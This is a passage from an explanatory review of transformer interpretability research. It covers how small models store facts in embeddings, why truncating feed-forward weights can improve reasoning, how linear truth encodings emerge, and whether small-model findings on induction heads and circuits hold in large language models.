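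Noroozizadeh and colleagues still consider the older account sufficient for unrelated facts, and they are unsure whether their own results extend to natural language. They warn that geometric storage may make facts harder to edit than storing them as pairs in a matrix would, because moving one embedding can change its relation to many others.

### Facts held in the embeddings

In 2026, Bietti returned to how transformers store facts in work with Shauli Ravfogel, Gilad Yehudai and Joan Bruna. Their task has N subjects, R relations and N attributes that all the relations share. Each relation pairs the subjects with the attributes at random, so unlike in the 2024 task, knowing the relation doesn't narrow down the possible answers.

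Ravfogel and colleagues prove that an embedding dimension of order R log N is enough. They give each attribute a code of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1, and join the codes of a subject's R attributes to form its embedding. The embedding of Marie Curie, for example, would have one block for Warsaw (birthplace), one for physicist (occupation) and one for Polish (native language). Equivalently, the embedding is a sum of R attribute vectors, each in its own part of the space.

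Attention then adds the requested relation to this vector, and the feed-forward layer selects the matching block. For each entry v of each block it computes

[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The number f is 0 in the requested block and at least 2 in every other. In the requested block the expression gives back v. Elsewhere, since v is only +1 or −1, both brackets are 0. Adding up the blocks leaves the code of the right attribute. The feed-forward layer contains no facts at all, only a rule for choosing between them.

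To see whether training produces something similar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, which makes 65,536 facts in the largest case. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to recall all of them, and 64 gave 99% accuracy. With frozen embeddings, the model needed 512 dimensions, and 256 gave only 55% accuracy.

The theorem's construction would use 6 × 16 × 12 + 1 = 1,153 dimensions, more than either trained network needed. The theory therefore predicts only how the dimension grows. A separate experiment tested this growth with 8 relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects. With learned embeddings, each doubling of the number of subjects added roughly the same number of dimensions. With frozen embeddings, each doubling multiplied the required dimension by about 1.4 if the feed-forward layer widened along with the embeddings,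 and by about 2 if its width stayed fixed.

Random facts can't be compressed, so reducing the dimension doesn't save much space. The construction has about as many parameters in total as a lookup, but the embedding table now holds the facts. In the 128-dimensional network, the table has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 entries, or eight per fact, while the feed-forward layer has about 131,000 weights, or two per fact. In the 512-dimensional network with frozen embeddings, the feed-forward layer has about 2.1 million weights, or 32 per fact. Storing facts in the table can save computation, because the model reads only the rows for its input tokens but uses every feed-forward weight for every token.

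Several tests support this division of labour. A linear map could recover each attribute from a subject's learned embedding, including for subjects not used to fit the map. When Ravfogel and colleagues altered an embedding to change one attribute, the model's answer for that relation changed to match, and its other answers mostly stayed the same.

In the most convincing test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained feed-forward layer, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and used the linear maps to calculate subject embeddings that encoded them. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. If the feed-forward layer had stored the old facts, accuracy should have been close to chance, as it was for the network trained with frozen embeddings.

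The theory also predicts which mistakes a model makes when it has too few dimensions. The blocks then have to overlap, so the selector should return a mixture. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 84 to 89% of errors were of the predicted kinds. In 78 to 84% of all errors, the model gave an attribute of the right subject for the wrong relation, such as Marie Curie's birthplace as her occupation, compared with 0.37% for random guessing. The share was 84% in the 48-dimensional model and 39% in a frozen-embedding model with similar accuracy.

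Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to hallucinations in which a language model confuses one capital city with another. The comparison is loose, because a model that confuses capitals has the right relation but the wrong subject or answer. Only about 6% of the errors involved a neighbouring subject or attribute. Naming the wrong capital is closer to the temporary stage in the 2024 paper.

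Chains of facts, such as "the mother of the wife of x", take much more capacity to recall in one pass. The model needs either a feed-forward layer wide enough to look up all NR facts or embeddings that contain every possible chain. Each subject has R^k chains of k steps, which is 65,536 for 16 relations and four steps. Writing out the intermediate answers avoids the problem, because each new token's embedding contains the facts for the next step. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models with learned embeddings were almost perfect at up to four steps and 16 relations when they wrote out the steps. The models of Noroozizadeh and colleagues handled longer chains without writing anything out, but the nodes on each of their paths were related in a way that random facts are not.

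### Traces in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with about half a billion to 14 billion parameters. Their dataset covered 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, and 42 relations between them. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to take the model's internal state at the subject's name and predict the output vector of the answer's first token. They then tested the probe on subjects it had not been trained on.

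They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the correct answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, 1/3 when it ranks third and so on, then averages these values. At the best layer, the average over the five models was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. The probe ranks the answer against the whole vocabulary, so these scores are far above chance.

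The language model Claude had compiled those facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a data set that matches Wikipedia text with facts from Wikidata. They used three of the models and kept only facts that each model got right. The probes ranked the right token first in 53 to 55% of cases, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

This evidence is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The probes show that a linear map can read the attributes from a pretrained model's internal state, but not that the model retrieves them this way. In the small networks, changing the embeddings and observing the answers had settled that question.

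The location is different too. In the pretrained models, the signal was already present in the input embeddings but was usually strongest well into the second half of the network. In a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about the same facts, however, the signal was easier to read from the embeddings than from the layer's output. Earlier layers in a large model may therefore assemble the description of a subject, especially when its name spans several tokens. If they do so partly by looking up facts in feed-forward weights, the older account could still be right about where many of the facts are stored, and the newer one could be right about the form in which later layers receive them.

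## Whether findings from small models hold in large language models

Bietti's small models are useful for interpretability only if some of what holds in them also holds in models trained on ordinary text. Researchers can test this to three standards. The loosest is similar behaviour, such as learning things in the same order or making the same mistakes. A stricter standard is a matching internal signal, such as an attention head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. The strictest is a causal intervention, where researchers change part of the large model and its output shifts as they would expect from the small model.

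Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so similar behaviour in small and large models proves little by itself about whether they share a mechanism. Finding an internal signal rules out some mechanisms, but a network can contain information that it doesn't use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* urges care about what researchers infer from its presence. The 2026 probes for facts in pretrained models provide only this kind of internal evidence, which is stronger than similar behaviour but doesn't show that the model uses the information.

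In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 130 million to 1 billion parameters on natural text, with or without added short runs of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, sometimes reversed. The copying data reliably made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot learning, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples of a task. At a billion parameters, the best of three mixtures with copying data averaged 24.3 over 14 benchmarks, against 24.2 for natural text alone. Removing the strongest induction heads reduced performance most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text, so the extra activity was largely redundant. This complicates the hope in *Birth of a Transformer* that the theory could guide data selection, because data that strengthen a circuit need not make the model more capable.

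### Removing the weights that favour "the"

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024), first posted as *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, seeks to explain why deleting part of a trained model's weights, especially in late feed-forward layers, could improve its answers on reasoning benchmarks. Sharma and colleagues had reported this surprising result in 2023. Their method splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple terms, each pairing one input direction with one output direction, then keeps the strongest terms and drops the rest. On many data sets the best setting kept less than a fifth of the terms. The dropped terms often favoured generic words such as "the".

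To reproduce this, Chen and colleagues added noise to the 2023 copying task. Half of the time, a noise token follows the fixed trigger instead of the string's own output. The noise token corresponds to "the" because it is the same in every string, so the model can predict it from the trigger alone. To predict the right output, the model has to find it in the string.

A trained two-layer transformer gave the noise token a probability of about 50%, as it should. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the string's own output a probability of about 98%. The second-layer attention head had learned to attend to places where that output followed the trigger and to skip those where the noise token did. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that feed-forward layers tend to store simple associations with the last token, while attention handles whatever must come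 from the context.

The proposed reason is that the feed-forward layer learns the noise much more easily than attention does. In a simplified one-layer model with N ordinary tokens, a noise rate α and step size η, the feed-forward layer receives the trigger directly, and its first gradient step puts the noise token ahead of every other token by about ηα. Attention starts out averaging over the whole string, and its first step gives a lead of only about ηα/N. With 65 characters and α = 0.5, the leads are about 0.5η and 0.008η. Attention also needs on the order of N training strings before its lead stands out from sampling error, while the feed-forward layer needs only a handful. A second theorem, which assumes unlimited data, shows that once the feed-forward layer has learned the noise, the next step on the attention weights favours the correct outputs over the noise.

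Chen and colleagues then truncated feed-forward weights in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters and many saved training checkpoints. They used 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. At training step 14,000, truncation raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. After "Madrid is located in", truncation raised the probability of "Spain" from 8% to 30% and lowered that of "the" from 50% to 3%. As in the small models, Pythia learned to favour "the" first, from about step 10, and started to prefer the right name only after about step 2,000.

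This meets the strictest standard, with the qualification that the researchers already knew truncation helps, so the small model explains the effect but did not predict it. The evidence on facts also rests on a single prompt, and according to the paper, rewording it as "Madrid is located in the country of" produces "Spain" without truncation.

Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were mixed. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after truncation for each number of worked examples in the prompt.

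| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt had one or two examples and hurt them when it had four or eight. Perhaps a longer prompt already steers the model away from generic continuations, so truncation only removes useful weights, but the experiment doesn't test this.

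Feed-forward layers also can't simply hold the knowledge while attention does the reasoning. If feed-forward weights store facts, deleting some of those weights should not make "Spain" more likely. Chen and colleagues count this example as reasoning because the answer combines "Madrid" with "located in". Alternatively, the fact may survive in the terms that truncation keeps, or in other layers.

Copying doesn't depend on attention alone either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in the small open models it examines, removing the feed-forward block from the layer with the strongest induction head hurt copying at least about as much as removing the head. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head. The best reply is that removing a whole block is a crude test, because copying may need the block's output even if the block does no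 copying. Chen and colleagues also claim only a tendency.

### A signal for true and false statements

Earlier research found that language models represent true and false statements differently. A single flat boundary can separate the internal states for "2 + 2 = 4" from those for "The capital city of France is Rome", and shifting the states across it can change what the model writes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai, Bietti and colleagues asked why training would produce such a boundary.

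Their explanation assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that notices a false statement can then better predict the next statement. To check the assumption, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event was factual. Only 2.1% of the confident labels were negative, but two mentions in the same article were both negative about twice as often as expected by chance. The check is indirect, because an article that correctly reports that something did not happen contains no false statement.

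In the artificial data, each string consists of a subject, an answer, another subject and another answer. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. "Correct" means only the answer that the data usually give for that subject. When there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of string it is improves the prediction of the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

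bits. This is 1 bit when half of the strings are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The model has one attention layer, which averages over the string, followed by normalization, which rescales every vector to the same length. As before, w_E marks embeddings and w_U output vectors. Let g(x) be the correct answer for subject x. Training gives the attention layer's matrix roughly the following pattern, shown here with all strengths equal to 1:

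W w_E(x) = w_U(g(x)) − w_E(x)

W w_E(y) = w_E(g⁻¹(y)) − w_U(y)

where g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct answer is y. A position that attends equally to both tokens receives the sum of these vectors, up to a scale factor. For "France, Rome" the sum is

w_U(Paris) − w_U(Rome) + w_E(Italy) − w_E(France)

which has length 2 if the four vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. For "France, Paris" everything cancels and the sum is zero. The strengths in a trained matrix are not all equal, so the cancellation is partial, but a true pair still leaves a shorter vector than a false one.

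Normalization turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. After a true pair, little is left over from the first statement, so rescaling increases the score of the correct answer for the next subject. After a false pair, the leftover terms make up much of the length, and the correct answers for the two subjects get equal scores. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a flat boundary separates true pairs from false ones at the first answer with normalization, but not without it.

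They also trained a one-layer transformer with learned embeddings and attention on 512 subjects, with 99% of the strings true. It memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that stage it assigned high probability to the correct second answer even in false strings. The boundary appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the high probability in false strings fell around the same time. A higher share of true strings delayed the boundary, which fits the smaller gain in prediction. Small transformers with feed-forward layers went through the same phases when trained on pairs of English sentences.

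The check in a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B, covered all three standards, using sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely when the test sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Ravfogel and colleagues also subtracted the average internal state for false sentences from the average for true ones, and added three times this difference at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences.

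These results show that Llama has a truth signal and that the signal affects its answers, but they don't show that cancellation and normalization produce it. A model that simply continues a visible run of wrong answers would also do worse after false sentences, and the steering result is consistent with many explanations of how the signal arises. Ravfogel and colleagues think the same mechanism is unlikely to apply in real language models, and call the small model a proof of concept.

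### Different circuits for the same task

One general objection to small-model research is that a small network may solve a task differently from a large one. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a clear example, though it does not discuss Bietti's models. Its task is a simplified version of the "Mary and John" sentences, in which the input contains two names, one of them repeated, and the model must output the other.

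A network with one layer and two attention heads got every string right. One head adds the scores of both names, and the other mostly raises the correct name and lowers the repeated one, so the wrong name roughly cancels out. By contrast, the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported in GPT-2 small passes information through several classes of heads in successive steps. Even a slightly different small network learned another solution. When Adhikari trained a network with two layers of one head each, the second layer relied on the first, and removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries almost entirely destroyed the network's accuracy.

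The best reply is that the tasks differ. Adhikari's strings have six tokens in fixed positions, and every training batch contained all 60 possible strings. Without information about position, the two-head network got only about 70% right. GPT-2 has to find the name in sentences of any length and structure, using the same weights for everything else it does. Adhikari suggests that having to perform other tasks may make circuits in large models more complex than a single task requires, and leaves open how much complexity the two-head circuit could handle.

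Another reason to expect the copying results to hold in large models is that others had already found the circuit in language models. The truth-encoding model proposes a mechanism that nobody had first traced in a large model, so the objection that small-model findings may not carry over applies to it much more strongly.

Anthropic's interpretability team also had the long-term aim of tracing complete mechanisms in large models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. This change in priorities does not test any theory of learning.

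### Induction heads and few-shot learning

Another objection is that induction heads, though present in large models, may not matter much there. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. Their test identifies induction heads by their copying behaviour, so a head in a large model can pass it without having the three matrices described in *Birth of a Transformer*.

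Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head compactly encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correctly labelled prompts, and measured how much this restored the correct answer.

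They then disabled heads of each type by replacing their outputs with an average. Some heads score highly on both measures, so they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads reduced it substantially.

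Differences in how in-context learning is measured explain much of the disagreement with the earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve from early to late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

Newer evidence suggests that induction heads matter somewhat more. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three language models built to a 3-billion-parameter design: an ordinary one, one that grew during training by duplicating layers, and one that runs a block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning, and induction heads mattered more for the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens. For both,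 the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. A circuit's importance can therefore change with the architecture, even at the same depth.

For tasks closer to copying, induction heads can still be essential in pretrained models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the task was to predict artificial token sequences from patterns in the prompt. Disabling all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than it had with those heads intact. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

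Neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Kapl and colleagues cite Bietti. Their results do not contradict his account of copying, but they weaken the inference from copying to few-shot learning, which *Birth of a Transformer* does not test. Copying and few-shot learning may still be indirectly connected. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. If they are right, a theory of how induction heads form would cover the first stage of few-shot learning, but the later change would still need to be explained.

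### What artificial text leaves out

Bietti's papers raise this last objection to their own models. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that their artificial data contain only one relation, while in real text the same subject takes part in many. Real facts also constrain one another. If A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, and nobody is both alive and dead. False statements in real text also follow patterns, since people are more likely to name the wrong city as a capital than to name a vegetable. Chen and colleagues similarly say that knowledge and context interact in more complex ways in harder tasks than in theirs.

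The usual reply is that researchers can add the missing properties one at a time and see what changes. Bietti and his co-authors have already added uneven frequencies, as in the Shakespeare and Zipf data, and a generic token that competes with the right answer.

Correlations can change which mechanism a network learns, as well as how fast it learns it. When facts formed a connected graph, the networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues arranged their embeddings to reflect the graph, a structure that random facts would lack. Adding one property at a time can also miss effects that require several together. This gap matters for truth encoding because in large models one boundary between true and false statements works across many subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their small English-language models on a single relation at a time, and left for later work whether the boundary carries over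 from one relation to another.
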